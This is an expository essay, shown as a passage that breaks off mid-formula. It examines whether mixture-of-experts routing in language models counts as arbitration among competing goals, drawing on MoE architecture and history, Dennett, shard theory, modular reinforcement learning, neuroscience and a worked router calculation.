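# Whether mixture-of-experts routing implements arbitration among goals

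## Mixture-of-experts models and the idea of experts as competing drives

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each piece of input. A small learned function, the router, scores the experts and picks which ones run. Many of the largest open language models use this design, including recent ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral. Because the router selects among experts, the experts might be something like drives, each pulling toward its own outcome, and the router might be what settles their conflicts. Judging this analogy requires knowing how the routing works and what philosophers and alignment researchers mean when they divide a mind into agent-like parts.

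### What a language model does with text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate writing, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same process produces translations, code and refusals.

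A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in which this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 43 layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector for "bank" can reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers call a token's vector at a given layer its hidden state.

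Attention and the feed-forward block each compute an output and add it to this vector rather than overwriting it. The running sum is called the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4-Flash keeps four such streams in parallel instead of the usual one. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into next-token probabilities. A component in the middle of the network therefore influences words or actions only indirectly, by adding a vector to the sum. The effect of that vector depends on what the later layers do with it.

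The parameters, the numbers that determine all these computations, start as random values. Training adjusts them in small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this training covered more than 32 trillion tokens. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and behave as an assistant.

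### What an MoE layer changes

In a dense model, which has no router, every token passes through the whole feed-forward block of every layer. A larger block gives the model more capacity, but ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) point out in *Mixture-of-Experts* that it also increases the computation needed for every token.

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many, called experts, and leaves attention unchanged. For each token, the router reads the hidden state and scores every expert, usually with little more than one matrix multiplication. The few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer multiplies each one's output by its routing weight and adds the sum to the residual stream. Some designs also have shared experts, which run for every token. *EMO* (2026), a study of how to make experts more modular, describes this standard form and the usual training objective.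 The network as a whole is trained on next-token prediction, with auxiliary terms that regulate the router, and no expert has a training objective of its own.

According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and 8 of the 128 run for any one token. That makes 6,144 experts in the model and 384 expert runs per token. Each layer has its own router, which selects experts anew for each token and could pick any of more than a trillion sets of eight. Two tokens in one sentence can take different paths, as ElKady and colleagues stress, and the same word can go to different experts in different contexts. An answer of 200 tokens therefore involves 9,600 separate selections. Anyone who claims that routing arbitrates among competing drives has to specify which of these selections do the arbitrating.

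Engineers adopted the design to save computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them on a given token, so it can store much more than a dense model that does the same amount of computation. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls MoE the main way in which production systems separate a model's capacity from the computation needed to run it. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites OLMoE, a small open model with 7 billion parameters and 1 billion in use per token, as able to outperform dense models that took six to seven times more compute to train. However, operators have to keep all the experts in memory, including the great majority that are idle at any moment.

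### From competing networks to trillion-parameter models

The architecture existed long before its present popularity. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) presented a learning procedure that divides a vowel-recognition task among several very simple networks. When a single network has to learn several different subtasks, the weight changes that help with one tend to interfere with another. Jacobs and colleagues therefore added a gating network, the ancestor of today's router, to allocate each case to one or a few of these small networks.

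"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" describes an experiment using two acoustic measurements of four vowels spoken by 75 people. Each expert could draw only one straight line between the vowels. In the one run described in detail, one expert learned to separate one pair of similar vowels, two others shared the second pair, and the remaining experts dropped out of the mixture. The mixtures reached the same accuracy as ordinary networks of similar size in about half as many passes through the data.

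In a companion paper, *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan presented a network with one of nine objects at one of nine places on a simulated retina and asked it to identify either the object or its location. The network had three experts of different complexity, and the gating network received only the task label. In every simulation, one of the more complex experts took over the "what" task and the simplest expert took over the "where" task. The experimenters had defined the two tasks and told the gating network which one was active, which weakens the resemblance to a small mind with two faculties. In further vowel tests, reported in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton found that the kind of input the gating network receives strongly influences how the experts divide the work.

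In these early systems the mixture was the whole model, and each expert produced a complete answer. In 2013, Eigen and colleagues put several mixtures inside a deeper network. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) took the decisive step toward the present form by placing an MoE layer between two layers of a recurrent language model, an older type of network that processes text word by word. The layer ran once for each position in the text and used only a handful of its experts each time. One series of models kept the computation per word at about 8 million multiply-and-add operations and always ran four experts, while the number available rose from 4 to 4,096. The largest model in the series had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 24 percent lower than its counterparts with the same computation. Other models in the paper had up to 137 billion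 parameters, which was very large for 2017.

Later milestones were GShard in 2020, Switch Transformers in 2021, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE in 2024, and Kimi K2 in 2025, according to the *‘MoE NN’ directory*, a reading list on gwern.net. Over the last few years, the share of a model's parameters used for each token has shrunk. Mixtral 8x7B uses about 13 of its 47 billion parameters, more than a quarter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 of 284 billion, and Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion of 1.05 trillion (Mistral, 2026), about 5 percent in both cases. The pools of experts have also grown. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts and Kimi K2 has 384 (*Tying the Loop*). Kimi K3 has 896 per layer, from which the router selects 16 for each token, alongside two shared experts (*GC-MoE K3*, 2026).

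In 1991, an "expert" produced an answer, whereas today it produces one of several vectors that are summed partway through a stack of dozens of layers. The picture of experts as rivals with positions of their own, which was natural for the older experts, therefore does not automatically apply to current ones.

### Where the drive reading gets its appeal

Much of the appeal of seeing experts as competing drives comes from the vocabulary of the founding papers. Jacobs and colleagues changed the training rule so that the experts would "compete rather than cooperate", and they referred to "the goal of a local expert". In the companion paper by Jacobs and Jordan, the gating network "mediates this competition".

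In context, "competition" and "goal" mean something more modest. The experts competed for training cases, and the network that did best on a case received most of the further training on it. An expert's "goal" was the output that training pushed it toward on that case. All the experts had the same correct answer as their target, so their goals did not conflict. Jacobs and Jordan also speak of the goal of the whole architecture, which was to model the distribution of the training patterns.

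The idea of experts as competing drives has some basis beyond the terminology, because a router does select among experts. An expert that isn't selected contributes nothing to that token at that layer, and a different selection means a different computation. But selection alone is weak evidence of arbitration among goals. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that in the first few layers of DeepSeek's latest generation of models, a predefined hash function (a fixed scrambling rule) assigns experts according to the token's ID number. Assuming that "kill" forms a single token, it goes to the same experts in those layers whether it occurs in a threat or in a question about stopping a computer process. These layers select experts, as the later ones do, but their selection cannot involve weighing one aim against another.

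The idea that each expert is a specialist lies between "the router selects" and "the experts are drives". *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the design naturally encourages this intuition, but that researchers disagree about it. Some report experts that prefer particular subject areas, while others trace the routing mainly to token identity or syntax. Even if experts were neatly divided by subject, that would not make them drives, since a spelling checker is also highly specialized but has no goal. A drive, in the sense used here, steers toward an outcome across varied circumstances, and evidence about which tokens an expert receives does not yet show that the expert does this.

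### Dividing a mind into simpler agents

Talk of goals inside a machine can be legitimate. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a strategy for predicting what a system will do. One treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. In his stock example, a chess computer's opponent could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but does far better to assume that it is trying to win. Dennett counts a system as a true holder of beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behavior reliably and extensively.

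Many philosophers find this too generous. Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine with every sensible reply stored in a table would pass any conversational test yet have no intelligence, so the inner workings must matter too. Neither view by itself establishes that experts are drives. Even if a chatbot as a whole is best predicted as something that wants to be helpful, it does not follow that expert 57 in layer 20 wants anything. To show that, someone would have to treat the expert itself as wanting something and find that this predicts more than the plain description that it adds certain vectors when certain hidden states arrive.

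Dennett also defended explaining a mind by agent-like parts, which philosophers call homuncular decomposition, after the homunculus or "little man" in the head. The traditional objection is that this leads to a regress. If a little man inside me sees the picture on my retina, he needs a smaller man inside his own head. Dennett answered in *Brainstorms* (1978) that the regress arises only if the little man has all the talents he was brought in to explain. A decomposition should divide the mind into a team of narrower and more ignorant members, then divide each of those in turn, until the parts are so simple that a mechanism can replace them and agent-like words are no longer needed.

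This gives a useful check on the drive reading, which needs a router far more capable than the real one. Suppose a model hesitates between answering a risky question and declining it, and someone explains the hesitation by an expert that wants to help, an expert that wants to avoid harm, and a router that judges which should prevail. That router would have to understand the question, the likely use of the answer and the relative weight of the two concerns, which is roughly the whole ability that needed explaining. According to *GC-MoE K3*, the router in Kimi K3 applies one linear map from 7,168 numbers to 896 scores, corrects each score by a fixed amount, and picks the top 16. Dennett would accept a part this simple at the bottom of an explanation. But if the model does weigh helpfulness against harm, the hidden state that the router receives must already reflect most of that weighing.

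### Subagents and shards

AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, has its own models of a divided agent. In subagent models, as LawrenceC summarizes them in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), an agent consists of several smaller agents, each of which maximizes a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), for example, models some systems as committees whose members can each veto a change, which accounts for behavior that no single utility function would fit.

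Kaj Sotala, who has applied the idea of subagents to human psychology, objected in a comment on LawrenceC's post that subagents need not be so rational. In his version, subagents send competing bids to a selection mechanism, which picks a winner based partly on which ones have predicted successfully in the past. Some subagents merely carry out habits. LawrenceC replied that "habitual subagent" is an odd phrase because "agent" seems to imply at least some pursuit of goals, and Sotala conceded that he had drifted toward "subsystems" and "parts" for that reason. His model is probably the closest thing in this literature to an MoE layer, but a router in use keeps no record of which experts predicted well and relies on the current hidden state and its trained weights.

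Shard theory, a research program started by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives up the assumption of rational parts more thoroughly. A shard is a computation that becomes active in certain contexts, influences decisions, and was formed by past reinforcement, meaning rewards that strengthened whatever came before them. The standard example is a baby who tastes sugar in juice and acquires a "juice shard", which then inclines the baby toward juice in similar situations. By default, shards don't plan. They make bids to a planner in ways that have worked before, such as bringing a memory of juice to mind. Some shards may be more agent-like, and the theory predicts that these will gain control over time.

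Experts fit this description only in part. Like shards, they are learned and numerous, are active in some contexts and not others, and influence the output jointly. LawrenceC, who writes as a sympathetic outsider to the program, notes that the theory leaves open how the bids combine and how much weight each shard has, and a router's weights might seem to fill that gap. But a shard is defined by its history and its influence on decisions, not by its location in the network. One shard could be spread over dozens of experts and the attention layers between them, and one expert could serve many shards or none. The experts' history doesn't fit the definition very well either. Training on next-token prediction shapes them long before anyone rewards the model for its behavior as an assistant, and Zhou and colleagues find that post-training largely preserves the ranking of the neurons by importance.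 By LawrenceC's account in 2022, shard theory had neither a precise definition of a shard nor a procedure for finding one in a given network, so it could hardly have established that experts are shards.

Some shard theorists go further and claim that a system's values are relatively independent of its architecture. On this view, two sufficiently large networks of quite different types should end up with similar values if they are trained on the same data in the same order. If so, the difference between an MoE model and a dense one would matter little for the shards in either. LawrenceC doubts the claim and points to small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), where a one-layer transformer uses three to five key frequencies and a different kind of network uses up to fifty. This is a fair reason to think that architecture can shape mechanisms, but it falls far short of showing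 that each expert has a separate goal.

Nobody seems to have defended the literal reading, in which each expert is a drive and the router arbitrates among them, in published work, although someone may well have done so in a forum post or blog. It is best taken as a natural inference from the vocabulary and the architecture diagram.

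## What would count as arbitration among goals

A system arbitrates among goals only if its parts have goals, those goals conflict, and the selection among them responds to how important or promising each goal is at the moment. Each of the five tests below is meant to exclude a particular ordinary explanation. The tests apply to any system with parts and a selector, whether it is an animal, a simulated robot or a language model.

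### Five tests

To pass the outcome test, each component must steer toward an outcome of its own across varied inputs. A component that steers changes what it does as circumstances change so as to reach the same result, as a thirsty animal turns toward water whichever side it is on. In a language model, the equivalent might be a component that pushes toward ending the conversation in any language and on any subject, and that pushes toward different words when the usual ones would fail. Specialization alone is not enough, because a component that handles only refusals may apply one fixed transformation whenever a certain kind of input arrives.

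The conflict test requires components to favor different outputs on the same input. If a hospital sends fractures to one doctor and rashes to another, it has no dispute to settle, even if the two doctors think differently. To apply the test to a mixture-of-experts model, researchers would have to run the experts that the router did not select and compare what they would have contributed. The difference must affect what the model writes or does, because any two networks with different weights produce different vectors.

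Even if the components have conflicting aims, the selection between them could depend on something unrelated to those aims. The priority test is therefore whether the selection tracks priority, need or expected value when topic and wording stay the same. This is hard to test in a language model because changing the priorities usually means changing the wording. If a request is routed differently after an instruction to be careful about safety, the router may just be responding to the word "safety". A better experiment would use two instructions made of the same words, such as "accuracy matters more than kindness" and "kindness matters more than accuracy", each followed by the same request. The experimenter would first identify which experts favor which aim, then check whether the request's routing shifts in the predicted direction across many such pairs.

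Rats have passed a well-controlled version of this test. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which rats learned to associate one lever with sugar juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then induced a state that mimics salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, although only their need for salt had changed since they learned about the levers.

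In the redirection test, intervening to change the selection should change which outcome the system pursues and leave its skill intact. A driver who changes destination still drives as well as before. If forcing a different choice of experts makes a model ungrammatical or bad at arithmetic, the experimenter has probably damaged a capability. Similarly, a model that stops refusing because it no longer understands the question has not acquired a different goal. The experiment therefore has to measure general competence as well as the outcome.

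Finally, to pass the course test, the selected component must govern a course of action rather than one token. Pursuing a goal takes time, but a router selects again for every token. If control switches back and forth within a sentence, no component has much opportunity to achieve anything. A system can still follow one course of action while choosing again at every step, provided that whatever it responds to changes slowly.

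### One learner for each need

Some artificial systems do arbitrate among goals. They come from modular reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and the usual approach combines all the agent's goals into one reward. A modular agent instead has several learners, each with its own reward, and combines their recommendations only when it has to act.

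Suppose an animal can go to food or to water, and has one learner for hunger and another for thirst. Each learner assigns a value to each option, and the animal takes the option whose two values have the higher sum.

| | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Thirst | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Sum with thirst doubled | 1.1 | 1.4 |

At first the animal goes to the food. Doubling thirst changes its values to 0.2 and 1.2, and the animal goes to the water, although the food and water haven't moved and each learner still prefers the same option. The arrangement arbitrates by adding values, without anything resembling a judge. This works because the values already express how much each option matters to each need.

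Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built an agent on this principle. It could move in four directions on a grid with four resources concentrated in different places, and it observed only the three-by-three patch around it. Its four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, each started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. Each level rose when the agent stood on the matching resource and otherwise fell by 0.004 per step. The modular version had four networks, one per need, and each estimated the future reward from each move for its own need alone. The agent added the four estimates for each move and took the move with the largest total, apart from occasional random moves. For comparison, the researchers trained a single network with the same total number of parameters on one reward that combined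 all four needs.

Need affects this agent's choices through the reward. With the settings that Dulberg and colleagues chose, the drive for each need is the square of its distance from the target. Raising a level from 1 to 2 reduces the drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7, whereas raising it from 4 to 5 reduces the drive from 1 to 0, a reward of 1. A good move earns more reward when a need is badly depleted, so the estimates from that need's network should differ more between moves and count for more in the sum.

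The modular agent needed almost no deliberate exploration. Learning agents normally start with a period of many random moves, and the single network improved as this period grew longer, up to 10,000 steps. With a period of one step, the modular agent matched or beat the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner explores while another is in control, because the agent then goes to places the first learner would not have chosen. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, they fixed one internal level at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The single network's control of the other three levels got worse and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. In a later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), they added that modular agents coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased, and proposed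 that the same advantages might explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

The agent does well on all five tests, though partly because of how it was designed. Each network learns from its own reward and has to reach its resource from many different squares. Because the resources are in different places, the networks must often favor different moves from the same square, and the internal levels influence which network prevails. Holding one level constant comes close to the redirection test, because it removed one need from the competition and the agent still served the others competently. The agent recalculates its sum at every step, but a level takes 250 steps to fall by one unit, so a pressing need can remain dominant for a whole journey.

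The single network also learned to keep all four levels near their targets. An observer who saw only an agent that eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty couldn't tell which design was inside. Millidge and colleagues make the reason exact with a closely related model. In their notation, the animal learns a separate value V<sub>i</sub> for each kind of reward and weights it by the current strength m<sub>i</sub> of the matching need, so that the total value of a situation x is

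V(x) = m<sub>1</sub>V<sub>1</sub>(x) + m<sub>2</sub>V<sub>2</sub>(x) + …

As long as the needs stay constant, this sum equals the value a single learner would learn from the combined reward. The two designs behave differently when a need changes, because the modular learner can reweight what it already knows, while a simple single learner has to experience the rewards again. The main reason to require the priority test is that a system of drives and a system with one blended aim can behave identically when priorities are fixed.

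Even the priority test doesn't prove that there are separate components. Other researchers have explained the rats' sudden interest in salt by planning, in which an animal knows what each lever leads to and works out how valuable that result would be now. Millidge and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in recordings of dopamine neurons and found that some responded most to signs of food and others to signs of fluid. They had 19 neurons from one monkey and describe the analysis as preliminary.

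### The brain as a mixture of experts

The best precedent for the drive reading comes from neuroscience, which also uses the term "mixture of experts". In *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts*, O'Doherty, Lee and colleagues (2021) propose that different expert systems in the brain suggest strategies for action and that the brain decides which of them should control behavior. The brain imaging and stimulation studies they draw on suggest that the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, is part of the mechanism. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* explicitly compares the brain with artificial networks. It describes a "manager" that arbitrates over the brain's learning processes and notes that the same architecture has proved effective for scaling deep networks. If the brain's mixture of experts arbitrates, it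 seems natural to say that an artificial one does too.

The difficulty lies in which systems the brain arbitrates among and how it weights them. O'Doherty and colleagues hold that the brain gives control to the systems whose predictions have been relatively reliable. The best-known pair are a model-based learner, which learns what each action leads to and plans ahead, and a model-free learner, which repeats actions that have been rewarded. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, describes one way to compute the arbitration. The model-based learner registers an error when an action has an unexpected result, and the model-free learner does so when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. The arbitrator estimates each learner's uncertainty from its past errors and gives control to the more reliable one.

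Competing learners can have the same goal. In the model used in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, all the experts predict the same reward, and they differ only in which features of the situation they use. Experts with small recent errors get large weights, and the action is the weighted sum of their proposals. This is a competition among methods, in which an expert loses influence by predicting badly. Competition between goals is different, since poor predictions about food are not what makes hunger give way to thirst.

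Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, describe a driver who turns quickly onto the usual route despite knowing that construction has blocked it. The habit and the plan lead to different turns, so the example meets the conflict test. But the driver has only one destination. The plan serves that goal, while the habit either serves it badly or merely repeats a movement without serving any goal. The brain may have to arbitrate between these two controllers, but that is not yet arbitration between two goals. The same is true of most other pairs to which researchers have applied the idea of arbitration. *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others* lists exploring versus exploiting what one knows, and learning by imitation versus learning by emulation, which are also mostly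 different ways of getting something.

O'Doherty and colleagues think the mechanism may be general and control many expert systems at once, including those for learning from other people. Some of those systems might well have different goals, but the evidence for weighting by reliability doesn't establish that they do.

*Neural basis of compositional control* (Chericoni, Fine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to arbitration among goals. Participants used a joystick to chase fleeing prey on a screen, often two at a time, with the more valuable prey moving faster. They were 50 healthy volunteers and 19 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The researchers modeled each player's movements as a mixture of two controllers, one for each prey, with a weight ranging from 0 (all effort on the less valuable prey) to 1 (all effort on the more valuable one). This model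 fitted better than one in which players always committed to a single prey. Players spent roughly 36 to 43 percent of the time steering by a blend of the two controllers.

The reasons players switched prey are relevant to the priority and course tests. When players switched, the two prey were on average equally far away, so players weren't simply turning to the closer one. A larger difference in value raised the odds of a switch by 4.7 percent in the patients and 2.1 percent in the volunteers, while time already spent on one prey lowered them by 14.7 and 12.0 percent. Some neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the frontal lobe, became more active about a tenth of a second before a switch, even after the researchers controlled for the movements and distances that help predict switches.

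People appear to blend pursuits too, so a router's blending of several experts' outputs is no objection to the drive reading. The experiment is a weaker precedent in other respects. The researchers inferred the two controllers from joystick movements, and they caution that their method often confused similar types of controller in simulations. They did not switch one controller off to see whether the other took over. Both prey also earned points in the same game, so the two "goals" look like two means to a higher score.

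### When a deliberation is a mixture

Another argument for the drive reading starts from real deliberation. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, studied groups of language-model agents that discuss a question before answering. They describe the discussion with a model from the social sciences in which each agent, in every round, mixes its original opinion, its current opinion and the opinions of its peers. Agents differ in stubbornness, meaning how strongly they hold to their original opinion. Under mild conditions the discussion settles, and the final answer is a weighted average of the opinions the agents began with:

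b(x) = π<sub>1</sub>(x)s<sub>1</sub>(x) + π<sub>2</sub>(x)s<sub>2</sub>(x) + …

Here s<sub>1</sub>(x) is the first agent's initial opinion on question x, and π<sub>1</sub>(x) is its eventual influence. If the influences were the same for every question, the group's answer would be a fixed average of the initial opinions. In experiments with GPT-5.4 Mini on multiple-choice questions, Bause and colleagues found that the parameters behind the influences varied with the question. The group's answer therefore has the form of a mixture of experts, a sum whose weights depend on the input, although nobody had trained a router. Influence went mainly to agents that were confident relative to the others, which helps only if more confident agents are more likely to be right. When agents are overconfident in their mistakes, the group can do worse than a fixed average.

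Suppose agent A puts a weight of 0.8 on its original opinion and 0.2 on B's current one, while B puts 0.2 on its original opinion and 0.8 on A's current one. If they talk until their views stop changing and the group then averages their final views, the result is a weighted sum of their original opinions, with 6/7 of the weight on A's and 1/7 on B's. If A initially gives an answer a probability of 90 percent and B gives it 20 percent, the group arrives at 80 percent. A program that computed the weighted sum directly would get the same result without any exchange of views, so one cannot infer deliberation from a weighted sum.

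Many weighted sums involve nothing like deliberation. *An Investigation of Vehicle Behavior Prediction Using a Vector Power Representation* uses a mixture of experts to combine several forecasts of where a car will be in the next few seconds, with weights that can depend on the traffic situation. In *Robust sound event detection in bioacoustic sensor networks*, the "experts" are four groups of 16 nodes in a single layer of a sound detector, and a side branch of the network adjusts each group's weight to the context. It would be strange to call the result a compromise among the four groups. An MoE layer in a language model is more like the sound detector than the discussion group, because its experts don't receive one another's outputs before the layer adds them up.

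Even the discussion group arbitrates mainly among beliefs, since its members are all trying to answer the same question correctly and disagree about the answer. Agents with opposed interests, such as a buyer and a seller, might also reach a compromise that a weighted sum describes, but we couldn't tell from the sum alone which kind of disagreement had been resolved.

### Whether a frozen expert is an agent

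The outcome test depends on telling a component that steers toward a result from one that merely tends to produce it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction precise with a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The definition can elaborate Dennett's intentional stance, with the advantage that experimenters can test whether a system meets it by changing what the system's actions lead to.

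Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, and 25 percent of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore yields the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left 30 percent. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these figures are reversed, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way. If reaching a square no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. By the same reasoning, catching a particular prey in the joystick game is only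 a means if players lose interest once it earns no points.

Suppose that the output of one expert in a trained language model tends to make a refusal more likely, and an engineer edits the later layers so that the same output makes a refusal less likely. A component that steered toward refusals would then change its output, but the expert cannot, because its weights are fixed and the same hidden state still produces the same vector. It is like a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues do not count such a thermostat as an agent, and in general they do not count a learned policy as one after training has ended.

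This standard is demanding, and there are two reasons not to treat it as decisive. First, a frozen policy may still reach food from any square on a grid, which is enough for a goal in the ordinary sense. Second, a frozen model can adapt to information in its input. If a prompt explains that the "delete" command now saves a file, a capable model may use the command accordingly, and the explanation could reach an expert through the hidden state. But to attribute this adaptation to the expert, a researcher would have to show that the expert's own contribution changes in a way that secures the same outcome as before. Attention and the earlier layers may have already made the adaptation when they produced the new hidden state.

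Including the training process changes the answer but doesn't support the drive reading. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its designers as an agent, since the designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater cooled. An expert together with its training qualifies for the same reason, since training would have pushed its weights in the other direction if the later layers had treated its output in reverse from the start. But the weights would have adapted to improve the model's next-token prediction, as every other expert's weights do. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* links each decision to the objectives that it adapts to for their own sake, and treats everything connected by such links as one agent. Applied to the training of an MoE model, it would group thousands of experts that share one objective into a single agent with many parts.

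*Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* contrasts networks in which the entire architecture maximizes a single objective with systems whose modules have distinct objectives. The standard MoE language model is the first kind of system, and the four-need agent is the second. The agent's networks were never frozen during the experiment, so if its moves had begun to lead in the opposite directions, each network could have relearned which way to go to meet its own need. Training on a single objective could still produce parts with diverging aims, but the evidence for such aims would have to come from what individual experts do.

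## What the router computes for each token

A router can resolve a conflict between goals only if it receives information about that conflict. In a standard MoE layer, the router receives only one vector, the token's hidden state, and it selects experts before any of them produces an output.

### One layer, step by step

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the router's calculation as

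g = Ph

The router computes a list of scores g = Ph, where h is the token's hidden state and P is a matrix of trained numbers with one row for each expert. To score an expert, the router multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry in that expert's row and adds up the products. An expert scores highly when h points in roughly the same direction as that expert's row.

Suppose the hidden state has two entries, h = (2, 1), and the layer has three experts and runs two of them for each token.

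| Expert | Row of P | Score | Routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 | 0.55 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | not selected |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.8) | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.8 | 0.45 |

The layer keeps the two highest scores, 2 and 1.8, and drops expert 2. It then turns the remaining scores into routing weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The powers are 7.39 and 6.05, which add to 13.44, so the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. Some models use a different function at this step but select experts in the same way.

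Experts 1 and 3 each process the full hidden state. If expert 1 outputs (0.4, −0.2) and expert 3 outputs (−0.2, 0.6), the layer multiplies these by 0.55 and 0.45 and adds them to get (0.13, 0.16). Ignoring the rescaling step that real models apply before the router, the residual stream moves from (2, 1) to (2.13, 1.16). The two outputs have opposite signs in both entries, so they partly cancel. This does not affect the routing weights, which would have been the same if the signs had matched. Expert 2 does not run, so the layer never computes what it would have contributed.

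### A selection made before any expert runs

The main obstacle to the drive reading is that an MoE layer selects experts before they process the token. The router therefore has no proposals to compare and no estimate of what would follow from each, and the layer adds up the selected experts' outputs whatever they turn out to be. In the four-need agent that Dulberg and colleagues built, each network estimated the reward from every move before the agent compared the estimates.

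*Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (Lv, Xie et al., 2025) treats this separation as an engineering flaw. The router has no direct access to the experts' abilities, so its choice is effectively a guess, and a bad guess can force an expert to adapt to tokens that don't suit it. The paper's alternative design has no router. Every expert performs the first step of its computation, the layer ranks the experts by the size of the result, and only the top few continue.

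As a preliminary test, Ly and colleagues removed the routers from two trained models and ranked the experts by the strength of their internal responses. Without retraining, Mixtral 8x7B kept up to 95 percent of its accuracy and Phi-3.5-MoE up to 71 percent. They then trained small models from scratch. The best router-free version averaged 44.5 percent over eight tasks, slightly above the 43.7 percent of the best conventional version in the same comparison. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also removes the ranking, so each expert switches on or off by comparing its own response with a learned threshold.

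These designs look more like a contest of bids than a standard router does, because each expert bids with the strength of its own reaction to the input. A strong reaction means only that the hidden state matches the expert's weights. Ly and colleagues write that an expert is "aware" of its capacity to process a token, which overstates what is measured, the length of a vector. A food-seeking network in the four-need agent bids with an estimate of how much food a move will bring, and neither router-free design computes anything equivalent.

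A standard router's scores do help predict how strongly experts will respond to a token. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows that when next-token training updates a selected expert, it changes the expert's input weights and the matching row of the router along the same direction, that of the hidden state the expert has just processed. Both therefore accumulate a record of the same tokens. The researchers fed 1,000 Wikipedia titles to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B and measured the experts' responses to the last token of each title. Experts with higher router scores responded more strongly, although the score is not used to compute the response.

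A router's score therefore partly predicts how strongly an expert will activate, but not what it will add to the residual stream. The finding concerns the expert's input weights. A separate output matrix determines the direction of the vector the expert adds, so two experts with the same score could push the model toward opposite words.

### Similar states receive similar scores

Because the router only multiplies and adds, it cannot give very different scores to two nearly identical hidden states. In its simplest form, the bound that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick use is

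‖Ph<sub>i</sub> − Ph<sub>j</sub>‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>‖

The double bars around a vector stand for its length, and ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any vector. In the three-expert example this factor is about 1.37, so two hidden states 0.1 apart receive lists of scores at most 0.14 apart.

This version is loose for real models, because it allows for differences between hidden states that hardly ever occur. Their Proposition 1 therefore takes the data into account:

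‖Ph<sub>i</sub> − Ph<sub>j</sub>‖ ≤ ‖PΠ<sub>r</sub>‖ · ‖Π<sub>r</sub>(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>)‖ + ‖P(I − Π<sub>r</sub>)(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>)‖

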